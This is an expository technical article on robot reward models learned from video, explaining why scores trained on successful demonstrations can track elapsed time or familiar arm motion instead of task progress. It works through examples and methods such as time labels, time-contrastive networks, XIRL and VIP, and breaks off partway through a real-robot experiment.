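# Video-learned robot rewards that track elapsed time instead of task success

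## How a robot's reward is learned from video

A robot reward model is a learned function that scores a robot's behaviour from camera images, usually together with a written instruction or a picture of the goal. Engineers use the score to train robots instead of writing a scoring rule by hand for each task. Many of these models learn from videos of people or robots doing tasks. The field has grown quickly, and *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) covers 114 methods that draw on large pretrained models. A recurring weakness is that the score can rise because time has passed or the arm has moved in a familiar way, even when the task has not advanced.

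### Policy, reward and value

A robot arm in a kitchen might be told to "put the bowl on the plate" while a camera sends it images throughout. The robot's policy is the function that turns what it observes into its next movement. An execution is one recorded attempt at the task, successful or not, and a demonstration is an execution that someone records for a robot to learn from.

Reinforcement learning improves a policy by trial and error. The robot attempts the task and receives a number, the reward, at each step. An algorithm then adjusts the policy so that it collects more reward on later attempts. The quantity it maximises is a sum over the whole attempt, which Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, write in the standard form:

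$$V^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}^{\pi}\left[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^{t} r_t\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\mathbb{E}^{\pi}$ is the average over the attempts the policy might produce. The discount factor $\gamma$, which is at least 0 and less than 1, makes later reward count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 at step 200 is worth about 0.13 at the start.

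A value function gives the total reward still to come, on average, if the policy continues from a given moment. Reward and value can differ widely at the same moment. For example, when the gripper holds the bowl firmly above the plate, the reward may still be zero while the value is already high. If the only reward is a 1 for completing the task, and nothing is discounted, the value is the probability that the policy will succeed. Researchers train both reward and value functions from video, and often use the output of either as a reward.

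### Why engineers want to avoid writing the reward

The simplest reward is 1 on completion and 0 at every other moment. It is easy to specify correctly but hard to learn from. *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine, 2026) describes this difficulty as credit assignment, meaning that the algorithm has to work out which actions, perhaps taken long before the reward arrived, were responsible for it. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a signal at the end cannot distinguish a movement that helped from one that made no difference or undid earlier work. And if an untrained robot never gets the bowl onto the plate, every attempt earns zero, so the algorithm has no basis for favoring one over another.

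In experiments on real robots, dense rewards, which give feedback throughout an attempt, have helped robots learn. *RARM* (2026) covers four manipulation tasks with budgets of 30 to 90 practice attempts, and a continuous progress signal helped most where the robot almost never succeeded while exploring. In *Event2Reward* (2026), a robot trained with a learned dense reward reached a set performance criterion in 15 minutes, compared with roughly 45 minutes with a success-only reward. Each method had only one training run, so the threefold gap is only a rough guide.

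Lee and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison in simulation. They trained reward models to predict either success or degree of progress from video of a whole attempt, then used each model to improve a policy on three manipulation tasks. The progress rewards, whether continuous or on a five-level scale, worked nearly as well as the simulator's true reward. The learned success-or-failure reward did significantly worse. The simulator supplied correct progress labels for training, which ordinary video does not include.

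An engineer can also write a dense reward by hand. For the bowl, it might give points for bringing the gripper close to the bowl, then for bringing the bowl close to the plate, with a bonus once the bowl rests there and the gripper is open. *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026), in its review of earlier work, lists completed sub-goals, the gripper's state and its distance from the object as common components. In simulation, such a reward takes a few lines of code because the program can read every position exactly.

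A real kitchen has no such readout, so the robot has to obtain its reward from its own sensors, as *The Ingredients of Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out. In *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (2019), Singh, Yang and colleagues list equipment that earlier teams installed for this purpose, including thermal cameras to track liquids, motion-capture systems to track objects and accelerometers to detect whether a door was open. Each new task required new equipment. They also note that a typical training run passes through tens or even hundreds of thousands of states, too many for a person to judge each one.

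Even with perfect sensors, the designer of a reward has to think of everything that matters to the task. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a car merging onto a motorway. A designer might reward it for matching the speed of the car ahead, but must also add terms for keeping a safe distance from the cars in front and behind, and then balance all the terms by trial and error.

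### What video offers

Learning from video seems to avoid this labour. In *Towards Generalist Robot Learning from Internet Video*, McCarthy, Tan and colleagues (2024) stress that the video freely available online was far larger and more diverse than the largest open robot dataset at the time of their survey, and that it covers the household chores people want robots to do. A video of someone setting a table shows the arrangement of objects people aim for and a sequence of steps that produces it.

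Video lacks a record of the actions in a form a robot can use. A cooking video, for example, doesn't include the joint angles and forces that a robot would need to reproduce it, and a human hand's movements would not translate directly into gripper commands anyway. This is a serious obstacle for methods that train a policy to copy movements. It matters much less for a reward model, which only has to score images. The robot can then use those scores to learn its own movements by trial and error.

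McCarthy and colleagues also note that raw video has no reward labels. For example, nobody has marked the frame at which the bowl was 60% of the way into place. Anyone who trains a reward model on video therefore has to derive a training target from the recording itself or have people or other models annotate it. The easiest target to obtain is a frame's position in its video.

### Inferring a reward from demonstrations

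Learning a reward by watching is older than the current models. In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* set out the problem of finding the reward function behind behaviour assumed to be optimal. This is the inverse of ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts from a reward and looks for behaviour. In Arora and Doshi's formal version, the learner starts with a set of demonstrations, each a sequence of states and actions, and a model of the environment without the reward. It then looks for the reward that best explains the demonstrations.

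Arora and Doshi favor learning a reward over copying the demonstrator because a reward transfers better. A small change in the environment can make a copied policy useless, while the reward still applies. If somebody moves the plate to the other side of the table, the copied movements miss it, but "bowl on plate" is still the right goal.

One drawback, which Ng and Russell noticed at the outset, is that many reward functions explain the same demonstrations. A reward of zero everywhere explains any demonstration, because it makes every behaviour equally good. For some purposes this ambiguity does little harm. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) proved that their algorithm produces a policy that performs close to the expert's, measured by the expert's own reward, even though it may never recover that reward.

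That reassurance applies to a learner whose aim is to match the expert. A reward model must also judge behaviour that no expert would show, and two candidate rewards can agree on every demonstration but disagree once a robot makes a mistake. For example, in a video of someone calmly setting a table, a reward for moving the bowl nearer the plate and a reward for elapsed time both rise. If a robot freezes halfway through the task, only the elapsed-time reward keeps rising.

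Video reward models face the same ambiguity with less information to resolve it, because they are given images without the actions. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) notes that most inverse reinforcement learning methods need fresh expert demonstrations for each new task. General-purpose video reward models are instead trained on many tasks at once, so that a single model can score a task it was not trained on.

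### Images, goals and instructions

A neural network compares images by first turning each one into an embedding, a vector (list of numbers) whose distance from other embeddings reflects something useful about the images. Comparing pixels directly works poorly because a shadow moving across the table can change more pixels than a bowl moving onto a plate.

The model also needs an input that specifies the task. This can be a goal image, which shows the desired result (here, the bowl sitting on the plate), or a language instruction, which states the goal in words. Zhang and colleagues describe a trade-off between the two. Instructions are easy to supply but can leave out physical detail. A goal image shows that detail, but someone has to provide it, and a change in camera angle or room layout can disrupt the comparison between the image and the video.

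A vision-language model is a large neural network, trained on images and text together, that can relate a picture to a sentence. Developers either ask such a model about a robot's video directly or train it further to output scores. Robometer, for example, adds scoring outputs to an existing vision-language model with about four billion parameters.

### Turning a score into a reward

If the reward model gives each image a score $s_t$ between 0 and 1, an engineer can use the score itself as the robot's reward at each step, $r_t = s_t$. The engineer can instead use a difference reward, which is the change in score from one step to the next, $r_t = s_{t+1} - s_t$.

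It matters whether the reward is the score itself or the change in score. Suppose the robot grasps the bowl, carries it over the plate, holds it there and then drops it on the table, and five successive images score 0, 0.4, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.3. If the reward is the score, the total is 2.3, and the robot gets as much for holding the bowl over the plate as for carrying it there. If the reward is the change in score, the robot gets 0.4, 0.4, 0 and −0.5. These add up to 0.3, the last score minus the first, because the intermediate scores cancel out.

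The first scheme can therefore reward a robot for delaying. If the attempt ends once the bowl is on the plate, a robot that hovers for 100 steps at a score of 0.8 collects 80 points, most of which it would miss by finishing early. Under the second scheme, hovering earns nothing as long as the score stays constant. Repeatedly lifting and lowering the bowl also gains nothing, because each descent cancels the reward from the lift.

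In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) defined a potential, $\Phi$, as a function that assigns a number to each state. They proved that adding the difference in potential between successive states to an existing reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged. With discounting, the added term is $\gamma \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$. Any other addition may change the optimal policy, unless one assumes more about the environment. They traced several well-known failures to such additions. In the best-known example, a simulated cyclist earned a bonus for moving towards a goal and learned to ride in a loop, collecting the bonus on every lap.

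The theorem guarantees only that adding this kind of bonus to a correct task reward does not change which policy is best. If the learned score is the only reward, there is no correct reward to preserve, and without discounting the best policy is whichever one finishes with the largest gain in score. Rewarding changes in the score stops the robot from accumulating reward by repeating a loop, but it does not correct a score that rises for the wrong reason.

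### What people use the scores for

The most prominent use of a reward model is training a policy. The model can score a robot's attempts as it practises, or score a fixed set of recordings from which an algorithm learns offline. Without reinforcement learning, a team can use the model to select the better executions in a large dataset for a policy to imitate, or to detect failures while the robot operates. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues applied Robometer to all four uses, and in their policy-learning experiments it gave success rates 2.4 to 4.5 times those of the best alternative. Others have used Robometer to decide when a robot should ask a person to step in.

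Errors in the scores matter more in some of these uses than in others. Choosing the best of several recordings only requires scores in the right order, and an error affects one choice. Liang, Lin and colleagues emphasise that in training the policy optimises against the score, so it can learn to exploit the score's errors. Zhang and colleagues caution that even if a reward improves a policy, it may not faithfully represent progress, because the outcome also depends on exploration, on how people reset the scene and on the policy itself.

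### The training videos almost all succeed

Large robot datasets are "heavily skewed" towards successful demonstrations, as Lee and colleagues put it. *World-VLA-Loop* (2026) explains that they were collected mainly for imitation learning, where a robot copies what it sees and a failed attempt is a bad example. Some newer datasets do include failures. RoboMIND has about 5,000 failed attempts by human operators, with notes on the cause. The dataset behind Robometer has more than a million recordings, including failed and suboptimal executions.

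Failures are also hard to label. For a successful video, a developer can label progress as rising linearly from 0 at the first frame to 1 at the last. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues point out that this shortcut doesn't work for a failed attempt, where progress may rise and fall several times, and that annotating it by hand is expensive. Developers have therefore had good practical reasons to train only on successes.

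In those recordings, the bowl gets closer to the plate as the arm follows its usual path and time passes. A model can fit the training data by tracking any of the three. But early in practice, a robot mostly fails. It misses the bowl, drops it or stops moving, and the reward model must score these attempts even though its training videos rarely included any like them.

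## Elapsed time, progress and success: why demonstrations cannot tell them apart

A reward model's score for a video frame might measure how far into the recording the frame is, how much of the task is done, or how likely the robot is to finish. Videos of successful attempts don't show which of these the model has learned.

### One task, four runs

Suppose a robot has to put a cup on a shelf and a camera records five frames. In the first frame, the cup stands on the table. In the second, the gripper holds it, in the third, the arm has lifted it to the height of the shelf, and in the fourth, the cup is above the shelf. In the last frame, the cup stands on the shelf and the gripper is open.

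Elapsed time is the fraction of the recording that has passed at a given frame. If the frames are numbered from 0 to $T$, frame $t$ has elapsed time $t/T$, which here runs 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1. It can be computed without looking at the images.

Task progress is how much of the task is fulfilled at a given moment. It depends on the task state, which is the set of required conditions that hold at that moment. In this example, each stage counts for a quarter of the task. The equal weights are a convention, but progress on any sensible scale must decrease when the cup falls. Success is whether the task is fulfilled at the end of the execution, so each recording has a single yes-or-no value for success.

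The table compares a successful run with three others. In the dropped run, the cup slips back onto the table after the third frame, and the arm finishes its usual motion without it. In the stalled run, the robot grasps the cup and then stops. The reversed run is the successful video played backwards.

| | $t=0$ | $t=1$ | $t=2$ | $t=3$ | $t=4$ | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time, all four runs | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | |
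| Progress, successful run | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | yes |
| Progress, dropped run | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | no |
| Progress, stalled run | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | no |
| Progress, reversed run | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | no |

In the successful run, elapsed time and progress agree in every frame. A model that outputs elapsed time would score perfectly on that run and give the other three runs the same rising curve.

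A fourth quantity is resemblance to demonstrated motion, which is how closely the arm's movement matches the demonstrations, whatever happens to the cup. In the dropped run, this resemblance stays high to the end because the arm still travels to the shelf and opens its gripper as usual. In the stalled run, the arm stops moving, so a score that follows the motion stops rising while a score that follows the clock keeps rising. The dropped run can therefore expose a score that ignores the cup, while the stalled run can expose one that follows the clock.

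### Success probability depends on the policy

Success probability is the chance that a given policy will complete the task from here. *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* defines it as

$$p_t = \mathbb{P}_{\pi}(S = 1 \mid o_0, \dots, o_t)$$

where $S$ is 1 if the execution ends in success and 0 if it doesn't, and $o_0, \dots, o_t$ are the images so far. The subscript $\pi$ matters. Once the cup has dropped, progress is 0. A policy that picks up dropped cups and tries again might still have a 90% chance of success, while one that carries on empty-handed has none. Liang, Lin and colleagues make a similar point about expected reward, which can stay high after a loss if recovery is likely.

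Success probability also moves differently over time. The same paper on success-probability rewards proves that the expected probability at the next step, given everything seen so far, equals the probability now:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[p_{t+1} \mid o_0, \dots, o_t] = p_t$$

If a policy succeeds in 90% of its attempts and all of them start alike, its success probability is already 0.9 in the first frame, before the cup has moved. Over a successful run, that probability rises only from 0.9 to 1, while progress rises from 0 to 1.

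Discounting also makes value depend on speed. *SUN* (2026), which concerns exploration in reinforcement learning, writes the value of reaching a goal as $\mathbb{E}[\gamma^{\tau}\mathbf{1}\{\tau<\infty\}]$, where $\tau$ is the number of steps until the robot reaches the goal and the second factor is 1 if it ever does and 0 otherwise. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the value is about 0.5 for a robot that always arrives in 69 steps. It is also 0.5 for a robot that arrives immediately half the time and otherwise never arrives, so the value alone doesn't show whether a robot is slow and reliable or fast and unreliable.

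### The case for time labels

A time label is a training target computed from a frame's position in a demonstration. Time labels are appealing partly because they are inexpensive, but there is also a mathematical argument for them. *TimeRewarder* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2026), which trains a model to predict how far apart two frames lie in a demonstration, presents this argument. It assumes that the robot receives a penalty of 1 at every step until it reaches the goal, that the dynamics are deterministic (each action in a given state always has the same result), and that the demonstrator is optimal (it reaches the goal in the fewest possible steps).

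The optimal value of a state, $V^*(s)$, is the highest total reward that any policy can collect from it. Without discounting, it satisfies Bellman's equation:

$$V^*(s) = r(s) + \max_a V^*(f(s,a))$$

The reward $r(s)$ is −1 everywhere except at the goal, where it is 0, and $f(s,a)$ is the state that follows action $a$. The values come from working backwards. At the goal the value is 0. One step earlier it is −1, and one step before that it is −2. At step $t$ of an optimal demonstration that reaches the goal at step $T$,

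$$V^*(s_t) = -(T-t)$$

The optimal value is minus the number of steps remaining. Discounting changes the values but not their order, so they still rise with every step towards the goal.

In the successful cup run, the optimal values are −4, −3, −2, −1 and 0. Dividing by 4 and adding 1 gives 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, which is elapsed time as a fraction of the total, $t/T$. Under these premises, labelling the frames of this video with $t/T$ is the same as labelling them with the optimal value on a different scale.

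The rescaling gives different labels to states equally far from the goal when demonstrations differ in length. If one optimal demonstration starts 10 steps from the goal and another starts 20 steps away, a state 5 steps from the goal gets a label of 0.5 in the first and 0.75 in the second. Labeling each state with the number of steps remaining avoids this.

A larger limitation is that the formula covers only the states an optimal demonstrator visits. In the dropped run, the cup is back on the table at $t=3$ and the robot needs about four more steps, so the true optimal value has fallen back to about −4, even though elapsed time has reached 0.75.

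### Where the premises fail

**Uneven pace.** Zhang and colleagues observe that reaching a major subgoal can move a task forward suddenly, while waiting, searching and careful alignment produce long plateaus. Suppose an operator spends six steps lining up the gripper, grasps the cup at step 7 and finishes at step 10. The frame with the cup in the gripper is now labeled 0.7, compared with 0.25 in the first video. Both videos have 3 steps remaining at that frame because the delay is already over, but the counts differ when the delay is still ahead. The labels also depend on when the recording stops. *To Err is Robotic* (2024) calls it common to assume that the last state of a demonstration is a success. If the first video ran for two more frames after the robot placed the cup, the first frame with the cup on the shelf would get 4/6, or 0.67, instead of 1.

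When pace varies enough, time labels can become almost impossible to predict from images. In *Is there progress in activity progress prediction?* (2023), de Boer, van Gemert and colleagues trained five networks to estimate what percentage of a video had elapsed, using videos of everyday activities, cooking and gallbladder surgery. They compared the networks with frame counting, a baseline that ignores the image and returns the average label for that frame number in the training videos. On the everyday and cooking videos, the networks mostly failed to beat this baseline, and most did as well or better when the researchers replaced every image with random noise. The images did help on the surgery videos, probably because particular instruments appear at particular stages. All five networks also beat frame counting on synthetic videos of a progress bar filling up, so networks of this kind can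 learn from images that show progress clearly.

Human operators rarely take the shortest route, and Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues (2025) don't assume that they do in *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models*. If a model predicts the expected number of steps to the goal, the negative of that prediction is the value of the demonstrator's own policy, however inefficient. They illustrated this with a simulated point that had to reach a target, using demonstrations that deliberately visited five other places first. A policy trained to copy the demonstrations reproduced the detours. The researchers then rewarded each reduction in predicted steps remaining, and the policy quickly became close to optimal. Time labels from imperfect demonstrations can therefore still be useful, but a high score means that this demonstrator usually finished soon after reaching that state.

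Real grippers slip, so the same action can lead to different results. Suppose grasping a cup by its handle takes one fewer step than grasping it by the body, but fails half the time. Successful videos include only the handle grasps that worked, and these always have fewer steps to go, so the handle grasp looks better.

Researchers have debated a related problem in policies trained to copy the actions in successful recordings. *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) pointed out that a recording may reach its goal by chance and so be a poor example to follow. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) argues that imitating successes does improve a policy, though conservatively, if the criterion for success matches the real objective. That defence hardly applies to time labels. If a robot tries both grasps equally often, reliable grasps make up two thirds of its successes, so a policy that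 copies those successes will favour them. A time label loses this information because it records only when a frame occurred.

The derivation assigns values to states, but a camera provides images, and two different states can produce the same image. Liu and colleagues give the example of a hand that reaches out to open a drawer and later retracts after placing an object. The sequence of images is $o_0, o_1, o_2, o_3, o_1, o_g$, where $o_g$ is the goal. The image $o_1$ appears twice, once 4 steps before the goal and once 1 step before it. A model that takes a single frame as input has to give the same estimate of the steps left both times, and the average of the two counts is 2.5.

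The averaged distance for $o_1$ also distorts the rewards for neighbouring steps. The estimated distances along the sequence are 5, 2.5, 3, 2, 2.5 and 0. If the reward is the reduction in distance, the robot loses 0.5 for moving from $o_1$ to $o_2$ and another 0.5 for moving from $o_3$ back to $o_1$, although both movements are correct. Some models predict a whole distribution, which could represent 4 and 1 as separate possibilities. But *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (2026) notes that existing models of this kind still report the expected value, which is again the average.

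Liu and colleagues suggest giving the model a window of past frames, which would let it distinguish the two visits. Zhang and colleagues likewise call for memory, because the first and second picks in a repeated task can look nearly identical. This is a sensible remedy, but a model given the history of an attempt can also infer how long the attempt has lasted.

### Successful videos do not determine the chance of success

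Even if the pace were perfectly regular, training only on successes would leave out something important. Suppose a developer trains a network to output $t/T$ and penalises the square of its error. For any one image, the output with the smallest average squared error is the mean of the labels attached to that image. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the result is

$$f^*(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{t}{T} \,\middle|\, x,\ S=1\right]$$

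This is the average elapsed time at which image $x$ appears in successful videos. It is conditional on $S=1$ because the developer left out the failures.

Suppose two robots each attempt the cup task 100 times. The first succeeds 90 times and the second 10 times. Every failure happens after the arm has lifted the cup, and every success looks like the successful run in the table. The developer keeps only the successes. At the moment of lifting, the first robot's success probability is 0.9 and the second's is 0.1, but that frame is labeled 0.5 in both datasets. The labels for the other frames are also identical, so regression produces the same model from both datasets.

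In statistical terms, success probability is not identified here, meaning that even unlimited videos of successes could not determine it. The number of videos gives the success rate only if someone also recorded the number of attempts. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026) reports that discarding failures is common practice.

The regression also does not determine what the model should output for images that never occur in a success. When the empty gripper is above the shelf in the dropped run, for example, the arm is where it was when the label was 0.75, but the cup is where it was when the label was 0. Either output is compatible with the training data, so the network's choice depends on how it generalises, including what it learned from other images before this training began.

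A model trained on time can generalise well. Ghasemipour and colleagues fine-tuned a large vision-language model to predict the number of steps remaining, then applied it to a two-armed robot inserting a peg into a socket. When the robot dropped the peg, the predicted number of steps rose. In another attempt, the socket began to slip, which was barely visible from one wrist camera, and the prediction immediately spread over a range of recovery times. These selected examples show that such a model can register a setback, but not how often it does. One plausible reason the prediction rose after the drop is that a dropped peg looks like the start of a demonstration, before the robot has picked it up.

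Recordings of failed attempts, labelled as such, remove the ambiguity about success probability for the policy that produced them. Some newer methods include these recordings. *ViVa* (2026), for example, separates the labels of successful and failed attempts by a fixed margin.

Evidence from a related problem suggests that leaving failures out of the training data can make a model too optimistic. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025) describes a model that generates video of what a surgical robot would do, so that researchers can estimate a policy's success rate without running the robot. When trained only on successes, the model often generated successes that would not have happened. Its error in the estimated success rate was 0.325, which fell to 0.140 after the researchers added failures.

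### How well elapsed time predicts progress

Zhang and An (2026), in *Is Your Robot's Memory Just a Clock?*, measured how closely time and progress agree in demonstrations of two simulated tasks that require counting. In one, a robot picks up and places a cube between one and five times, then presses a button. In the other, it carries a cube back and forth between two targets up to three times.

The predictor received only the current time step and output the number of completed repetitions that was most common at that step in other demonstrations. It was right 89% of the time on the picking task and 80% on the carrying task, compared with 47% and 42% for always guessing the most common count overall.

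The link is just as strong in some real data. On demonstrations with exactly three repetitions, from two datasets in which people operated real robots, the predictor was right 92% and 93% of the time. On broader collections with a less regular pace, it was right 62% and 75% of the time, still far above guessing. Long pauses were also rare. Zhang and An report them for three human-operated datasets, two real and one simulated, and in each the robot stood still for two seconds or more in fewer than 2% of demonstrations. They caution that whoever prepared the public versions may have trimmed idle frames.

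Zhang and An then tested whether a robot uses this cue. They studied a policy's memory, the stored frames it uses to choose its next movement, and their experiments involved no reward model. The memory held 32 frames spread evenly over the attempt so far, each stamped with its time step.

The researchers made the robot pause twice for five seconds, which changed nothing in the scene. Successes fell from 47 to 16 out of 50 on the picking task and from 44 to 10 on the carrying task. In nearly all the failures, the robot ended the task before completing enough repetitions. In a control condition, the robot paused in the same way, but the researchers kept the pause frames out of its memory. Successes returned to 45 and 47, so the interruption itself was harmless.

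They also changed the time stamps without adding a pause. Multiplying them by 1.5 cut successes on the picking task from 47 to 18, and every failure was an early stop. Multiplying them by 0.5 cut successes to 24, and nearly all the failures were extra repetitions. These opposite errors are strong evidence that the policy was using time to estimate how much it had done.

A policy trained without the time stamps still fell to 21 and 14 successes under pauses, because frames of the robot standing still took up places in its memory. Adding pauses to the training demonstrations didn't solve the problem either. On the picking task, pauses no longer made the retrained policy worse, but only because it had become worse at counting when there were no pauses.

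Zhang and An used a different memory that helped more. It collapsed any stretch in which the scene returned to an earlier state into a single frame, so that memory advanced with events. This at least doubled the number of successes when there were pauses, without retraining. However, the method relied on exact readings from the simulator, and it sometimes treated a genuine repetition as a period when nothing happened, because putting a cube down and returning to it also restores an earlier scene.

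Of two independently developed policies that store something at every step, one fell from 50 successes to 7 with pauses on the picking task, while the other fell only to 47. A reward model that receives a sequence of frames can also count them, and each model has to be tested to find out whether it relies on that count. A model that receives a single frame cannot count frames, but when every demonstration follows the same path, the arm's position indicates the elapsed time almost as well as a clock.

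## Rewards from distance to a goal image

Some reward models directly predict a frame's position in its video. An older family of methods instead uses the timing of frames to train an embedding, then rewards a robot for bringing its camera image closer, in that embedding, to an image of the finished task.

### Time-contrastive networks

Sermanet, Lynch and colleagues (2017), in *Time-Contrastive Networks*, trained an embedding on sets of three frames. Two cameras film the same scene. The first frame is the anchor, $x^a$. The positive, $x^p$, shows the same moment from the other camera, and the negative, $x^n$, comes from a different moment in the same recording. Training adjusts the network $f$ until

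$$\|f(x^a) - f(x^p)\|^2 + \alpha < \|f(x^a) - f(x^n)\|^2$$

In words, two views of one moment must lie closer together than two different moments, by at least the margin $\alpha$.

Two views of the same moment can look very different, while neighbouring frames from one camera look almost the same. To satisfy the inequality, the network's output must therefore depend on what changed between moments, not on the camera angle. In a pouring video, as Sermanet and colleagues explain, that could be the amount of liquid in the cup or the pose of the hands, either of which is enough to satisfy the loss.

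A second variant needs only one camera. The positive is a frame within 0.2 seconds of the anchor, and the negative is a frame more than 0.4 seconds away from it.

To turn the embedding into a reward, someone records one demonstration. Its frames have embeddings $v_1, \dots, v_T$, and the robot's own camera images have embeddings $w_1, \dots, w_T$. The reward at step $t$ is

$$R_t = -a\,\|w_t - v_t\|^2 - b\,\sqrt{c + \|w_t - v_t\|^2}$$

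where $a$, $b$ and $c$ are constants. The first term dominates when the robot is far from the demonstration, and the second keeps the reward sensitive when the match is already close.

The researchers trained the two-camera version on about an hour of video of people pouring, people handling cups in other ways, such as tipping them over, and robot arms moving cups. A real robot then used one video of a person pouring as its demonstration. After ten rounds of ten attempts, it could consistently pour beads into a cup. It failed with the one-camera embedding, which was trained on the same footage.

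Sermanet and colleagues also checked what the embedding had captured by matching each frame to its nearest neighbour in another video and comparing the two frames' human labels. One two-camera model was wrong 7.8% of the time about whether the hand was touching the container. It was wrong 31.5% of the time about whether the receiving cup contained liquid, compared with 48.4% for random matching. The embedding therefore captured hand contact much more reliably than the result of the pouring.

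The reward also depends on pace because it compares the robot's frame $t$ with the demonstration's frame $t$. A robot that does everything correctly at half speed falls further behind the demonstration with each frame. Zakka, Zeng and colleagues (2021), in *XIRL*, call this a limitation for tasks that robots perform at different speeds or whose steps can come in a different order.

### From a demonstration to a goal

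XIRL removes the time index. Zakka and colleagues train the embedding on videos of several differently shaped agents doing the same task. The procedure takes a frame from one video, computes a weighted average of the most similar frames in a second video, and then finds the frames in the first video that are most similar to that average. The training penalty is the squared gap between the search's starting and ending times. This encourages the network to give matching stages of the task similar embeddings, whichever agent performs it.

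The goal $g$ is the average embedding of the last frames of all the demonstrations, and the reward for an image $s$ is

$$r(s) = -\frac{1}{\kappa}\,\|\phi(s) - g\|^2$$

where $\phi$ is the embedding and $\kappa$ sets the scale. A slow agent and a fast one now get the same reward for the same image. In a simulated sweeping task, average demonstrations took between 48 and 111 steps, depending on the agent's shape. Agents with a shape that was absent from the training videos learned faster from this reward than from the other learned rewards in the comparison.

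An embedding like this serves one task. In *R3M*, Nair, Rajeswaran and colleagues (2022) trained a general one on Ego4D, a large collection of first-person video of everyday activities. They combined time-contrastive training with a loss that aligns video with written descriptions and a penalty that keeps the embedding compact. They used R3M as a fixed vision system for policies, and others later tested it as a reward.

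### Value-implicit pre-training

*Towards Universal Visual Reward and Representation via Value-Implicit Pre-Training* (Ma, Sodhani and colleagues, 2022) derives an embedding, VIP, from reinforcement learning. The method treats each video as an attempt to reach its own last frame and gives a reward of −1 at every step until then, as in the argument for time labels. But its value function takes both the current image and a goal image, so a single network could score any task that a picture can specify.

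The starting point is the search for a policy that collects the most reward while staying close to the behaviour in the videos. Nobody can solve that problem directly, because the videos do not record actions. It has a mathematical dual, however, which is a second optimisation problem with the same optimum. If the dynamics are deterministic, the dual involves only images:

$$\max_{\phi}\min_{V}\ \mathbb{E}_{p(g)}\Big[(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{\mu_0(o;g)}\big[V(\phi(o);\phi(g))\big] + \log \mathbb{E}_{(o,o';g)\sim D}\big[\exp\big(r(o,g)+\gamma V(\phi(o');\phi(g)) - V(\phi(o),\phi(g))\big)\big]\Big]$$

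Here $g$ is a goal frame, $\mu_0$ is the distribution of first frames, and $o$ and $o'$ are consecutive frames from the dataset $D$. For a fixed embedding, the minimisation lowers the value of the first frame. The second term limits how far that value can fall, because the exponential grows when the value of a frame drops below the reward plus the discounted value of the next frame. The outer maximisation adjusts the embedding to raise the value of the first frame.

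Ma and colleagues avoid training a separate value function by defining value as negative distance in the embedding:

$$V(\phi(o);\phi(g)) = -\|\phi(o)-\phi(g)\|$$

Raising the first frame's value means moving it closer to the goal, so the objective can be read as contrastive, with the goal as the anchor and the first frame as the positive. A time-contrastive network would instead push those two frames apart, since they are the furthest apart in time. The frames in between act as negatives, although no term repels them directly. They spread out because each frame has to be about one step further from the goal than the next, and these steps add up.

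Writing $d(o)$ for the distance from $o$ to the goal, the loss in VIP's published pseudocode is

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}[d(o_0)] + \log \mathbb{E}\big[\exp(1 + \gamma\, d(o') - d(o))\big]$$

The first term pulls the first frame towards the goal, and the second falls when earlier frames lie further from the goal than later ones. In the final loss in the paper's main text, the distances inside the exponential have the opposite signs to those in the pseudocode, but the derivation leads to the pseudocode's signs.

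Liu and colleagues proved that this loss has no lower bound. For the five-frame cup video with $\gamma = 0.98$, the distances 3.88, 2.94, 1.98, 1 and 0 give a loss of about 0.08. Multiplying every distance by 10 lowers the loss to −8.2, and multiplying by 100 lowers it to −91. Training can therefore reduce the loss indefinitely by scaling up the embedding, without putting the frames in a better order.

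Inflation does not worsen the order of the distances. Liu and colleagues report that when training produces a useful embedding, its distances are roughly the correct ones multiplied by a constant, and training appears to converge. They object that nothing guarantees this outcome. Dinesh Jayaraman co-wrote both their paper and VIP, so the criticism comes partly from VIP's own team.

### How VIP performed

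VIP's reward is a difference reward, the reduction in distance from one image to the next, $d(o_t) - d(o_{t+1})$.

Ma and colleagues trained VIP on about 72,000 clips from Ego4D, with no robot footage, and froze it. They tested it in a simulated kitchen on 12 tasks, each from three camera angles and with three random seeds. At every step, a planner simulated 32 candidate action sequences and favoured those whose last image was closest to the goal image. VIP solved about 30% of the tasks, rising to 44% when the planner considered more candidates. With the other embeddings, considering more candidates often lowered the success rate, because the planner found images that scored well even though the task was not done.

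VIP and R3M used the same videos and the same network architecture. Policies that copy demonstrations performed about equally well with either model as input, succeeding 53.6% of the time with VIP and 55.9% with R3M. VIP's advantage as a reward therefore probably does not come from better visual features in general. The link between the first frame and the goal seems to matter more. A simpler variant, trained only to make consecutive values consistent, beat the older embeddings when the arm started near the object, but was far less effective than VIP when the arm started further away.

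On a real robot, the researchers collected 20 demonstrations for each of three tasks. For a fourth, closing a drawer, they used 10 demonstrations and 20 failures. They trained one policy to copy every recorded step equally and another to give more weight to steps with a high reward. Each policy made ten attempts per task.

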